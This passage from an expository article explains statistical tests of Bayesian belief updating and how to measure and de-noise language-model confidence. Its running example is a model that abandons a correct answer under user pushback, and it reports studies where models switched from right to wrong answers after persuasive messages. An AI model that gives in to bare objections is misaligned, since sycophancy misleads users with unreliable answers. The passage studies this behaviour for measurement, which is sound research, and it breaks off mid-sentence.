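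The effect of overreaction on the average belief is less obvious, because overreaction makes beliefs too high after support and too low after a denial. But the two errors differ in size. Doubling β raises the belief after support by 30 points and lowers the belief after a denial by only about 4, because a belief already near zero has little room to fall. Support is less common than denial, but not by enough to cancel this difference, so an overreactor's average belief also drifts towards one half. An underreactor's larger error is moving too little when the source contradicts her, so her average belief drifts away from one half.

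Augenblick and Rabin prove that these signs hold for any accuracy of the source and any correct starting belief other than one half. The size of the gap is a less reliable guide, because it grows with the severity of the other three biases but shrinks again when underreaction is extreme. Someone who ignores every message has no movement and no uncertainty reduction, and so passes the test.

### Telling the four biases apart

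The sign of excess movement sorts four biases into only two groups. Augenblick and Rabin separate the biases further by comparing each person's movement and uncertainty reduction with those of a Bayesian who hears the same messages.

| | Gains less certainty than a Bayesian | Gains more certainty than a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Moves more than a Bayesian | Base-rate neglect | Overreaction |
| Moves less than a Bayesian | Underreaction | Confirmation bias |

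In the example above, base-rate neglect and underreaction both reduce uncertainty by 0.022, about half the Bayesian's reduction, but base-rate neglect produces nearly seven times as much movement as underreaction. Overreaction and confirmation bias both reduce uncertainty by 0.098, more than twice the Bayesian's reduction, and they also differ in movement.

For longer streams, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the pattern holds when beliefs start at one half and every message comes from an equally accurate source. The results for base-rate neglect and confirmation bias hold only after enough messages, and the confirmation bias result also requires an α above 2.

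Unlike the movement test itself, this classification needs the Bayesian's figures, which an analyst can calculate only if she knows how good the evidence was. Suppose she doesn't, and sees only that someone who started at 20% had an average movement of 0.138 and an average uncertainty reduction of 0.098. Those are the overreactor's figures in the example, but a person with an α of ½ and a source that is right 92% of the time would have similar ones, 0.124 and 0.099. The analyst would need a lot of data to tell the two people apart, and she would still have to guess the source's accuracy.

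The Rome conversation has the same ambiguity. With the invented objection rates, an objection has a likelihood ratio of one half, and the model's confidence fell from 90% to 40%. A β of about 3.8 would explain the fall, which would mean that the model gave the objection far too much weight. An α of about 0.13 would explain it equally well, which would mean that the model weighted the objection correctly but gave far too little weight to its earlier belief that Rome is further north. Only the first is sycophancy in the strict sense, because it gives the user's view too much weight.

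A researcher can distinguish the two explanations only by including cases where the user doesn't object. The lack of an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, so a Bayesian's confidence would rise to 94%. Confidence would rise to nearly 99% in a model with a β of 3.8, but fall to 70% in one with an α of 0.13.

Augenblick and Rabin suspect that analysts could distinguish the biases without knowing much about the evidence, by comparing how beliefs move at different times or in different situations, but they leave that for future work.

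### Long conversations

#### Forgetting the earlier messages

Base-rate neglect takes its name from experiments on how people use background statistics. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that 30% of the group were engineers, and others that 70% were. Whatever a sketch suggests, Bayes' rule makes the odds of "engineer" about 5.4 times as high in the second case. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high. In the formula, that is an α of roughly 0.12.

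Benjamin and colleagues assume that people discount their prior belief each time they receive a message, even if that belief was formed from earlier messages rather than a statistic. With an α of ½, a message has its full weight when it arrives, half after the next message and a quarter after the one after that. A person who starts at 50% and hears from sources that are each right three times in four can never become more than 90% confident, even if every source agrees. Her beliefs never settle, because the last few messages always carry most of the weight.

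Weak support can even lower a strong belief. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Rome is further north, and the user makes a remark that is twice as likely if this is true. A Bayesian's confidence would rise to about 95%. With an α of ½, the model's confidence would fall to 86%, because discounting the prior lowers it more than the remark raises it.

At the extreme, when α is zero, only the latest message counts. If sources are right three times in four, belief jumps between 25% and 75%, and reverses after three messages in eight. Average movement passes 0.9 by the tenth message, while a Bayesian's could never exceed 0.25. A calibration check would not detect this error. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such a person is well calibrated, since the claims she rates at 75% are true 75% of the time.

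#### How large the effects are

Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who start with a belief of one half, receive 20 messages that are each correct 75% of the time, and then learn the truth. The table gives the normalized ratio, which is 1 for a Bayesian.

| Value of the exponent | Ratio if α has this value and β is 1 | Ratio if β has this value and α is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
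| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

In this setting the ratio is almost the same as β, though Augenblick and Rabin regard that as a coincidence. Base-rate neglect has a much larger effect. An α of 0.75 gives a ratio of 2.44, and with more messages the ratio would rise without limit. A long conversation can therefore make mild forgetting look worse than serious overreaction.

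Confirmation bias is harder to detect from the ratio, which falls no lower than 0.87 before rising again. The reason seems to be the last step, when people learn the truth. Consider someone with an α of 3 who starts at one half. The first message takes her to 75%, and she rises to 90% even if the second contradicts it. She soon becomes almost certain of whatever the first message suggested. At that point she has moved too little, with a total movement of at most 0.125 against an uncertainty reduction of nearly 0.25. But the first message is wrong a quarter of the time, and learning the truth then moves her belief almost the full length of the scale. That raises her average movement to at least 0.31, which is more than her initial uncertainty of 0.25.

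An entrenched language model's beliefs could appear to move too little or too much, depending on whether the analyst adds the correct answer to the end of the stream. It would make sense to calculate the statistic both ways.

A bias can be harmful even when its ratio is close to 1. Augenblick and Rabin imagine the biased person betting against a Bayesian after each message. The two trade a security that pays $1 if the claim is true, at a price halfway between their beliefs. With a β of 0.75, she underreacts, and her ratio is 0.73. She loses 21 cents on average over the 20 bets. With an α of 1.25, her ratio is closer to 1, at 0.90, but she loses an average of 55 cents.

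Smaller biases take a lot of data to find. Augenblick and Rabin ran another set of simulations with 100 messages per stream and counted how often the test rejected Bayesian updating at the 5% level. With 100 streams, it detected a β of 1.2 in 62% of samples, a β of 0.85 in 63% and an α of 0.95 in 70%. With only ten streams, it detected them in 9% to 13%, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. The usual alternative, which checks whether each change in belief predicts the next one, detected these biases in at most 24% of samples, even with 100 streams.

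### Forecasters, baseball and betting

In Augenblick and Rabin's three datasets, movement was about 20% too high for the geopolitical forecasters, about 7% too low for the Fangraphs baseball algorithm and close to right for the Betfair betting market.

Many of the forecasters came from professional societies and research centres, and the organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. About 64% of them individually had positive excess movement, so a few erratic people can't account for the whole result. If their evidence resembled the simulated messages, either a β of about 1.2 or an α slightly below 0.95 would explain the 20%, and the ratio can't be used to tell which.

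The Fangraphs result is harder to explain as a psychological bias, because the algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the past ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest three possible causes. The algorithm may have too few similar games to draw on, which makes its estimates fluctuate. It may also lose useful information, as it would if it gave a team a 100% chance of winning at 2–0 and then a 75% chance at 2–1. But both of these should produce too much movement, and the algorithm had too little. The third cause fits better. Baseball may have changed so that leads which used to be fairly safe became safer still. The algorithm would then underestimate the leading team's chances, and its estimates would tend to move further towards the team already ahead.

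Betfair's near-perfect balance turns out to conceal two opposite errors.

### Weak and strong evidence

Most laboratory studies find that people underreact to evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) suspected that this was because those studies used fairly strong evidence. A survey of 21 earlier papers found no case where a single piece of evidence was less than 60% accurate.

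In an experiment with 500 people, a computer chose one of two card decks at random, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and drew a card. After seeing the suit, participants estimated the probability that the computer had chosen each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits to test 16 strengths of evidence. At the weakest, the suit identified the right deck barely more than half the time, and at the strongest, about 95% of the time. Participants could win a larger bonus for accurate answers.

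Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a Bayesian's log odds change by S, but participants' log odds changed by about 0.88 × S^0.76.

| How often the card identifies the right deck | Belief implied by the curve | Weight on the evidence (Bayesian = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
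| 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The middle column also shows the belief in the deck that the card favours. A Bayesian's belief would equal the figure in the first column. Both decks were equally likely at the start, so base-rate neglect couldn't have affected the answers.

To explain this pattern, Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They therefore shift their estimate of its strength towards a typical value, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence weaker. Consistent with this, the pattern was more pronounced in people whose answers were more erratic, and it faded with practice. It also disappeared when the evidence was plainly worthless, with 96% of answers staying at exactly 50% when the two decks were identical.

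In a follow-up with another 500 people, the starting probability of the green deck was a half, a third or a quarter. The pattern was much the same, and participants gave their prior a weight (α) of about 0.94. That is only mild base-rate neglect, but in Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, an α of 0.95 produced 14% too much movement over 20 messages.

The researchers also wanted a task that felt less like a maths exam, so they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a series of made and missed shots. A basket is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight that a calculator based on past games gave them, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the calculator's weight.

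To see whether markets do the same, Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to different stages of about 260,000 sporting events on Betfair. In all five sports, prices moved too much early, when news tends to be less informative, and mostly too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, followed a similar pattern, moving too much until about ten trading days before the options expired.

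The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence because nobody knows how informative each piece of news was. Augenblick and colleagues use the time remaining as a proxy for informativeness, and they acknowledge that other biases, such as base-rate neglect, can also produce excess movement.

The same person can therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence without the test detecting either error. Suppose someone follows the curve from the card experiment and is 80% confident before each message. Her ratio is about 1.34 for messages that are right 55% of the time and about 0.80 for messages that are right 90% of the time. If she hears roughly 28 weak messages for every strong one, her average excess movement is zero, even though she has misjudged every message. A language model that gives in to bare objections and resists good arguments could pass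 the test for the same reason. Language models do seem to share this pattern, as a later section describes.

The remedy is to test weak and strong messages separately. Augenblick and colleagues stress that messages must be sorted by something known in advance, such as the time remaining in a game. In a study of pushback, that could be whether the user gives a reason. Sorting conversations afterwards by how much uncertainty fell would make even a Bayesian look biased. In the Rome example, the Bayesian's uncertainty rises when the user objects and falls when the user doesn't, so she would seem to overreact in one group and underreact in the other.

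## Measuring a model's confidence and correcting for noise

The calculations so far assumed that each reported probability was exactly what the person or model believed. With a language model, researchers first have to extract the probability, and every method of doing so adds errors. Random errors are a particular problem for a movement test because they look like changes of mind.

### Four ways to read a probability

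A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. To measure a model's confidence that Rome is further north than New York, a researcher can ask it to answer A for yes or B for no, look up the probabilities of A and B, and rescale them to add up to 100%. This method requires no sampling, but most deployed models don't expose these probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

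Token probabilities can also be far too extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option factual questions. They had to divide the logarithms of the odds between options by 4.1 before the probabilities roughly matched how often the model was right. With two options, that adjustment turns 99% into 75%. This greatly changes the result of a movement test, since a swing from 99% to 1% has a movement of 0.96, while the adjusted swing from 75% to 25% has a movement of only 0.25. It seems best to fit any adjustment on separate questions, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did, and to settle on it before looking at the conversations.

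A model's measured confidence in an answer also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the probability of the same words in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most of the effect on their comparisons came from the wording of the instruction. A researcher who rewords the question halfway through a conversation could therefore record a large change in belief even if the model's belief had not changed.

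The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but the answers are coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

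If token probabilities are available, a researcher can get a finer reading from the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes starting the model's report with "0." and measuring the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 means 0.95 and 8 means 0.85. If the model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reading is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.91. The reading can never go above 0.95 or below 0.05, which is a drawback for confident models.

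A third approach is to ask the original question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If the model answers Rome in 16 of 20 samples, the reading is 80%. This also works with any model that allows random sampling, but it takes more queries and adds sampling error. Any overconfidence in the token probabilities carries over to the reading, since those probabilities determine how often the model picks each answer.

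Finally, a second model can judge how much confidence a text conveys. In their study of simulated experiments, Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge other models' reasoning in this way. On one dataset, they also tried two other judges, whose estimates had correlations above 0.8 with GPT-5-mini's. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, however. The estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the models and how much from the judge.

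### How well the readings agree

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree a lot. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet each measure helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, so stated confidence isn't just a noisy copy of the token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Activity just after an answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, on top of what the answer's token probabilities explained.

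The readings also get less accurate once a user pushes back. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models trivia questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. The table shows calibration error for two of the models, measured as the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

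| Reading | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 6.4 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 22.9 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 58.2 |
| Share of repeated samples | 19.8 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 25.5 |

No single way of reading the model's confidence was best throughout, and all of them got worse. If a movement test on any of these readings rejected Bayesian updating, it therefore couldn't show whether the model had updated badly or the reading had become a less accurate measure of the model's beliefs. Running the test on two different readings would help, because a fault that appears in both is less likely to come from the measurement.

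In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct check. They had four open models from 2024 play guessing games in which each turn normally adds a clue, then replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint is valid and answering "Yes." An empty exchange has a likelihood ratio of one, so it shouldn't change any belief. But when Qwen2.5 72B was guessing a city, the probability it gave that its guess was right rose from 52% to 67% after an empty exchange. Across 40 combinations of model, game and method of measuring confidence, real clues produced a statistically significant change in 27 and empty exchanges in 18.

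The measure that did best in that study was the model's confidence that the clues so far are sufficient to show that the guess is the only correct answer. It was often much better calibrated than the others, and it tended to fall after an empty exchange. However, it would be a poor choice for a movement test because the proposition changes with each new clue, and anyone who knows that more clues are coming can predict that they will eventually be sufficient.

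### Asking on a copy of the conversation

Asking a model how confident it is can change the belief the question is meant to measure. "How sure are you?" looks a lot like pushback, and if the model answers "90%", that number stays in the context and may pull its next answer toward 90%.

The solution is to measure confidence in a side branch. After each turn, the researcher copies the conversation, adds the confidence question to the copy, records the reading and discards the copy. The original conversation continues without the question, so in the Rome example the model would see its own answer and the user's objections, but never the percentages it had reported. If the researcher needs several readings, each can come from a separate copy.

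The question should have the same wording and answer options every time. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of declining to answer and told it to be careful, its original choice remained the most probable of the four real answers in only 82% of cases. Confidence should also be measured at the same point each time. Gemma 3 27B seems to assess its answer just after writing it, before anyone asks it to, so a reading taken before the model replies to an objection may differ from one taken afterwards.

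### Keeping the proposition fixed

Logging only the model's confidence in its current answer can miss a complete reversal. Suppose a model is 90% sure of answer A, and after an objection it is 90% sure of answer B. The logged confidence stays at 90%, but the probability of A has fallen from 0.9 to at most 0.1, a movement (squared change) of at least 0.64.

If A and B are the only options, the movement is exactly 0.64. Uncertainty is 0.09 both before and after, so the excess movement is also 0.64, and the log would record none of it.

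Zhang, Li and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in whatever answer it gave at each turn. In 23.7% of the conversations where that confidence rose after a persuasive message, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The tester should choose one proposition before the conversation starts and ask about it at every turn. The question should be "What is the probability that Rome is further north than New York?" rather than "How confident are you in your answer?" For questions with several options, the model can give a probability for each, with the total fixed at 100%. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses this kind of prompt and adds "None of the above" when the question is open-ended. It notes that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers.

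When the researcher knows the correct answer, tracking a model's confidence in it can give a different result from tracking confidence in the model's current guess. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tracked both, though their purpose was to see whether confidence rises as clues accumulate, not to test belief movement. They scored the trend from −1 (confidence always falls) to 1 (it always rises). For the percentages that Llama 3.1 8B stated in a game of twenty questions, the score was −0.06 for the current guess and 0.38 for the correct answer.

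In a movement test, tracking only the correct answer makes a Bayesian look biased. Suppose she gives four options 25% each and then learns which one is right. Her belief in the correct option jumps from 25% to 100%, so its excess movement is 0.375, which is its movement of 0.5625 minus the 0.1875 fall in its uncertainty. Each wrong option falls from 25% to zero and has an excess of −0.125. The four excesses add up to zero, but a researcher who tracked only the correct option would see a large excess every time. It is safer to track all the options, or one chosen without using the answer key.

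### Why noise looks like overreaction

Suppose the model's belief is p but the reading is r = p + e, where e is a random error. Assume the errors average zero, have variance s², and are unrelated to one another and to the beliefs. At the next turn, the belief is p′ and the reading is r′ = p′ + e′.

The change in the reading is (p′ − p) + (e′ − e). When we square it and take the average, the two errors add s² each, so measured movement is too high by 2s². Measured uncertainty, r(1 − r), is too low by s² on average, both before and after the step, so this error cancels when we subtract to get the uncertainty reduction. Noise therefore adds 2s² to excess movement at every step.

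The false excess comes from the formula for excess movement, (2r − 1)(r − r′), where r is the earlier reading and r′ is the later one. The earlier reading appears twice, so its error is squared, and a squared error can't average to zero. The later reading appears only once, so its error averages out. If noise varies from turn to turn, the false excess in each step is twice the noise variance of the earlier reading.

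Augenblick and Rabin derive the same result. They add that errors must shrink as beliefs approach 0% or 100%, because readings would otherwise fall outside the scale or stop averaging to the true belief.

Suppose a model would favour Rome in 80% of samples, and a researcher estimates this rate from 20 samples per turn. The variance of each estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20, or 0.008, so the false excess is 0.016 per turn. That is more than the 0.0137 that Augenblick and Rabin found in human forecasters, and about five times the average movement of the Bayesian in the Rome example. Even if the belief never changed, ten turns would produce a false excess of 0.16, which equals the model's entire initial uncertainty. Reducing the false excess to 0.001 per turn would take 320 samples at each turn.

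When a reading is a share r of m independent samples, the researcher can estimate its noise from the samples themselves. On average, r(1 − r)/(m − 1) equals the variance of the reading. Subtracting twice that amount from each step's excess movement removes the bias. Other types of reading don't have such a simple formula.

Noise pushes the Martingale Score, the slope of changes in belief on prior belief, below zero. A reading that is too high by chance tends to come before a fall, and one that is too low tends to come before a rise. If V is the variance of the true beliefs across the data, the measured slope for a Bayesian is about

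−s² / (V + s²).

If s² is 0.008 and beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, V is 0.04 and the slope is −0.17. With the same s² and a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is −0.44. A negative slope is supposed to indicate overreaction, so both tests would wrongly classify a rational agent as overreacting.

Augenblick and Rabin didn't think noise was a serious problem in their data. They simulated a Bayesian whose readings were accurate to within about 5 points either way, 95% of the time, when her belief was 50%. Her ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was 1.022 instead of 1, and with errors twice as wide it was 1.084. To explain the forecasters' ratio of 1.20, the errors would have to be nearly 25 points either way, which seemed implausible for people reporting their own beliefs. But errors almost that large are normal when a language model's belief is measured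 as a share of 20 samples, which has a margin of error of about 22 points at a belief of 50%.

### Rounding

People round their probabilities too, and in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations this mostly made little difference. Rounding to the nearest 1%, 2% or 5% left the ratio within 0.002 of 1, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094. But the effect varied erratically with the accuracy of the evidence. With 5% rounding, the ratio ranged from 0.986 to 1.050.

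A language model that reports 95 or 100 most of the time is rounding heavily. Small changes in belief don't show up until one moves the report from one commonly reported number to another, which the test records as a jump.

Reports of 100% are the worst case. A Bayesian who is certain can never change her mind, so any later drop counts as excess movement, and no rise is possible to balance it. Suppose a Bayesian is 98% sure but reports 100%. The next message has a 20% chance of lowering her belief to 90% and an 80% chance of raising it to 100%. Those average to 98%, so she is updating correctly. In her reports, the drop from 100% to 90% has an excess of 0.10 and the other outcome has none, so her average excess movement appears to be 0.02.

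Asking the model again doesn't necessarily expose rounding. If the model reports every belief between 93% and 98% as 95%, it will give the same report on every copy of the conversation, and the reading will look perfectly precise. Rounding errors also tend to persist from one turn to the next, which violates the assumption that errors are unrelated.

A different scale might help a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. But one step on the 0-to-20 scale is 5 percentage points, and they didn't study whether the scale tracks changes in belief. Digit probabilities seem more promising, at least for beliefs that aren't close to certainty. Averaging reports from many copies of the model can also work if the model sometimes reports 90 and sometimes 95, in proportions that shift with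 its belief.

### Correcting for noise with neighbouring turns

Akke and colleagues used a judge model to measure beliefs, and the size of its errors was unknown, so they developed a correction for each of their two tests. Both corrections use readings from neighbouring turns.

For the Martingale Score, the difficulty is that the same error appears in the prior belief and in the change that follows. Akke and colleagues therefore bring in the reading from one turn earlier as what statisticians call an instrument. Call three successive readings r₁, r₂ and r₃. Instead of dividing the covariance of r₃ − r₂ and r₂ by the variance of r₂, they calculate

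covariance of (r₃ − r₂) and r₁ ÷ covariance of r₂ and r₁.

The error in r₁ doesn't appear in r₂ or r₃, so it drops out of both covariances on average. For a Bayesian, r₁ can't predict the change from r₂ to r₃, so the corrected slope is zero.

For excess movement, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. The changes r₂ − r₁ and r₃ − r₂ share the error in r₂, with opposite signs. If r₂ is too high, the first change looks too large and the second too small. A Bayesian's true changes are uncorrelated, so the product of the two measured changes averages −s². Multiplying this average by −2 gives 2s², the false excess per step. If the estimate is negative, they replace it with zero, so the correction never raises excess movement.

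Akke and colleagues checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent. The agent searched for the best combination of components, received a noisy score for each combination it tried and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. They then added random errors to those beliefs, large enough to match the noise they had estimated in the language models' data. The table shows the results from 300 simulated searches.

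| Statistic | Value expected from noise alone | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess movement per step | +0.0250 | +0.0241 | −0.0013 |
| Martingale Score | −0.0397 | −0.0352 | +0.0021 |

Without correction, both tests would have shown a perfectly rational agent overreacting. Both corrected values were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corrections also worked in a second simulation, where beliefs were mostly close to 0% or 100% and the assumptions about noise were less realistic.

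This check shows only that the corrections keep a rational agent from being wrongly flagged as irrational. For an irrational agent, the subtraction can give a badly wrong result. Suppose there is no measurement noise, and a model's belief in Rome falls from 80% to 40% when the user objects, returns to 80% when the user wavers, and keeps alternating. Each pair of successive changes has a product of −0.4 × 0.4, or −0.16, so the method estimates a false excess of 0.32 per step. Subtracting this from the real excess of 0.16 per step gives −0.16, so the model appears to move too little even though it changes its mind at every message.

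The method can't distinguish an overshoot followed by a reversal from a random error, because both make successive changes go in opposite directions. It assumes that true changes are uncorrelated, which holds for a Bayesian but is what the test is meant to check. Similarly, if a model overshoots for one turn and then returns to where it should have been, the instrument removes the overshoot as if it were an error in that turn's reading.

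The subtraction can also remove too little noise. If a model tends to keep moving in the same direction, its successive changes have a positive product, which can hide the noise.

A positive excess that remains after the subtraction is therefore fairly good evidence of overreaction, as long as the errors are unrelated from turn to turn and the model doesn't tend to keep moving in one direction. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction in their models after applying the corrections. A corrected value near or below zero is harder to interpret, especially in conversations with pushback, where reversals are one of the main things researchers want to find.

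### Taking two readings of the same belief

Side branches allow a correction that doesn't depend on how beliefs change from turn to turn. The correction below follows from the formula for excess movement, but Akke and colleagues didn't test it.

The bias arises because the earlier reading appears twice in (2r − 1)(r − r′). A researcher can instead make two copies of the conversation at that turn, take a separate reading from each, and use one reading in each place:

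(2r_a − 1)(r_b − r′).

No error gets multiplied by itself, so if the errors in r_a, r_b and r′ are unrelated and average zero, the average result is (2p − 1)(p − p′), the true excess movement. Swapping r_a and r_b and averaging the two results makes fuller use of the data.

For example, suppose the true belief stays at 80% and each reading is equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low. The usual formula gives an average excess of 0.005. With two readings, (2r_a − 1) is either 0.7 or 0.5, but (r_b − r′) averages zero in both cases, so the average excess is zero.

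There is an equivalent way to do this by subtraction. The squared gap between the two readings, (r_a − r_b)², averages 2s², so the researcher can calculate excess movement with r_a alone and then subtract the squared gap. The same idea works for the Martingale Score:

covariance of (r′ − r_a) and r_b ÷ covariance of r_a and r_b.

In the example where the model alternates between 80% and 40% without noise, the two readings are always identical, so nothing is subtracted and the excess stays at 0.16 per step. This approach also works on the first change in a conversation, whereas both of Akke and colleagues' corrections need three successive turns. That matters for pushback studies because many contain only one objection.

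A second reading also helps a researcher choose which conversations to study. If she keeps only those where the model starts at least 90% confident, she will select readings that are too high by chance, and the next readings will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. She can avoid this by selecting on one reading and running the test on two others.

The two readings have to be separate attempts to measure the belief. If the researcher turns off random sampling, asking twice with the same wording will normally produce the same answer, so the gap between readings will be zero however large the error is. If a judge model supplies the numbers, showing it the same text twice reveals only the judge's randomness, so the original model should write a new reply for each reading. Using two slightly different wordings can expose some errors that a single wording would repeat. Neither step removes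 an error that all the readings share, such as a tendency to report 95%.

Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose of the test. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if large random swings are real changes in a person's beliefs, the test should count them as a departure from Bayesian updating. With a language model, two copies of the same conversation contain the same evidence, so a difference between their readings can't be a response to anything the user wrote. Someone who wants to know how the model weighs evidence should remove the noise. But a user normally gets one reply per turn, not an average over twenty copies. If the model tells her 90% and then 70% by chance, she gets unstable advice, and the uncorrected figure reflects that better.

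## Testing whether current confidence predicts the next change

The movement test checks the martingale property indirectly, by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty. A more direct check is whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. A Bayesian's current belief doesn't, because she would already have made any change she could foresee. He et al. turned this check into a statistic, the Martingale Score, and used it to study language models reasoning without a user.

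### The Martingale Score

To calculate the score, a researcher collects many pairs of beliefs, each made up of a prior belief p and the belief p′ that follows it. She plots the change, p′ − p, against p and fits a straight line:

change in belief = intercept + slope × prior belief.

The slope is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1 and the line crosses zero at a prior of 50%, a belief of 90% rises to 94% on average, and a belief of 10% falls to 6%. He et al. call this pattern entrenchment, because beliefs move further in the direction they already lean. With a slope of −0.1, the 90% belief would fall to 86% on average, and the 10% belief would rise to 14%. That suggests overreaction, since beliefs that overshoot tend to move back.

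A Bayesian scores zero on this test. The slope is the covariance of the prior, p, and the change, p′ − p, divided by the variance of the prior. The covariance is the average of p × (p′ − p), minus the average prior times the average change. By the martingale property, the change averages zero at every value of p, so both terms are zero. As with the movement test, this assumes that messages arrive about as often as the Bayesian expects.

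He et al. considered two alternatives to the slope. One was the share of variation in belief changes that the prior explains, but this also depends on how much beliefs move for other reasons. The other was to predict only the direction of each change, which ignores its size and gave results that looked random.

The score needs many separate questions, because the slope for a single stream is misleading even on average. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the belief that both land heads starts at 25%. If both tosses land heads, the stream is 25%, 50%, 100% and its slope is +1. Heads then tails gives −3, and tails on the first toss gives −1. The average over the four equally likely outcomes is −1, even though the beliefs are perfectly Bayesian. Pooling the steps from all four outcomes before fitting the line gives the correct slope of zero. A researcher should therefore fit one line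 to all her conversations instead of averaging a separate score for each.

### When the two tests agree

The excess movement in one step is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which is the same as −2 × (p − ½) × (p′ − p). The average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the two averages, and the covariance here is the slope times the variance of the prior. So, over any set of steps,

mean excess movement = −2 × [slope × variance of prior belief + (mean prior belief − ½) × mean change].

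If prior beliefs average 50%, or if the changes average zero, the last term disappears, so a positive slope goes with too little movement and a negative slope with too much. If the slope is 0.1 and prior beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, mean excess movement is −2 × 0.1 × 0.2², or −0.008 per step. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it is only −0.0005, which would be hard to detect with the movement test.

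The tests can disagree when beliefs start on the same side of 50% and drift in the same direction. Each row of this table shows two conversations, which is enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test.

| Changes in belief | Martingale Score | Mean excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 94%, 10% to 6% | +0.10 | −0.032 |
| 90% to 80%, 70% to 60% | 0 | +0.060 |
| 90% to 75%, 60% to 33% | +0.39 | +0.087 |
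| 90% to 95%, 70% to 60% | +0.75 | 0 |

In the top row, both tests indicate entrenchment. In the next row, every belief falls by 10 points. The prior belief doesn't predict the size of the fall, so the Martingale Score misses the drift, but the movement test detects it.

The row with falls to 75% and 33% uses the earlier example of two models that each divide their odds by three when a user objects. Both gave way, and excess movement is positive. But the Martingale Score is also positive, because the less confident model fell by more percentage points, and a positive score looks like entrenchment. In studies of pushback, if the proposition is always "the model's first answer is right", most beliefs start above 50% and most objections lower them, so a model that gives way to every user could be mistaken for a stubborn one.

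The last row shows the opposite failure. The stronger belief rose and the weaker one fell, and their effects on excess movement cancel out.

A simple precaution is to enter each conversation twice, once for the proposition and once for its negation. A fall from 90% to 75% then also appears as a rise from 10% to 25%. This makes the mean prior exactly 50% and the mean change zero, so the tests can't give conflicting results. The two models that gave way would score −0.51 instead of +0.39. But this version would also give zero for the last row, so the ordinary slope and the mean change are worth calculating too. The duplicates add no information, so each pair has to count as one observation when calculating standard errors.

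### Models reasoning on their own

He and colleagues applied the score to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick). They chose three kinds of question:
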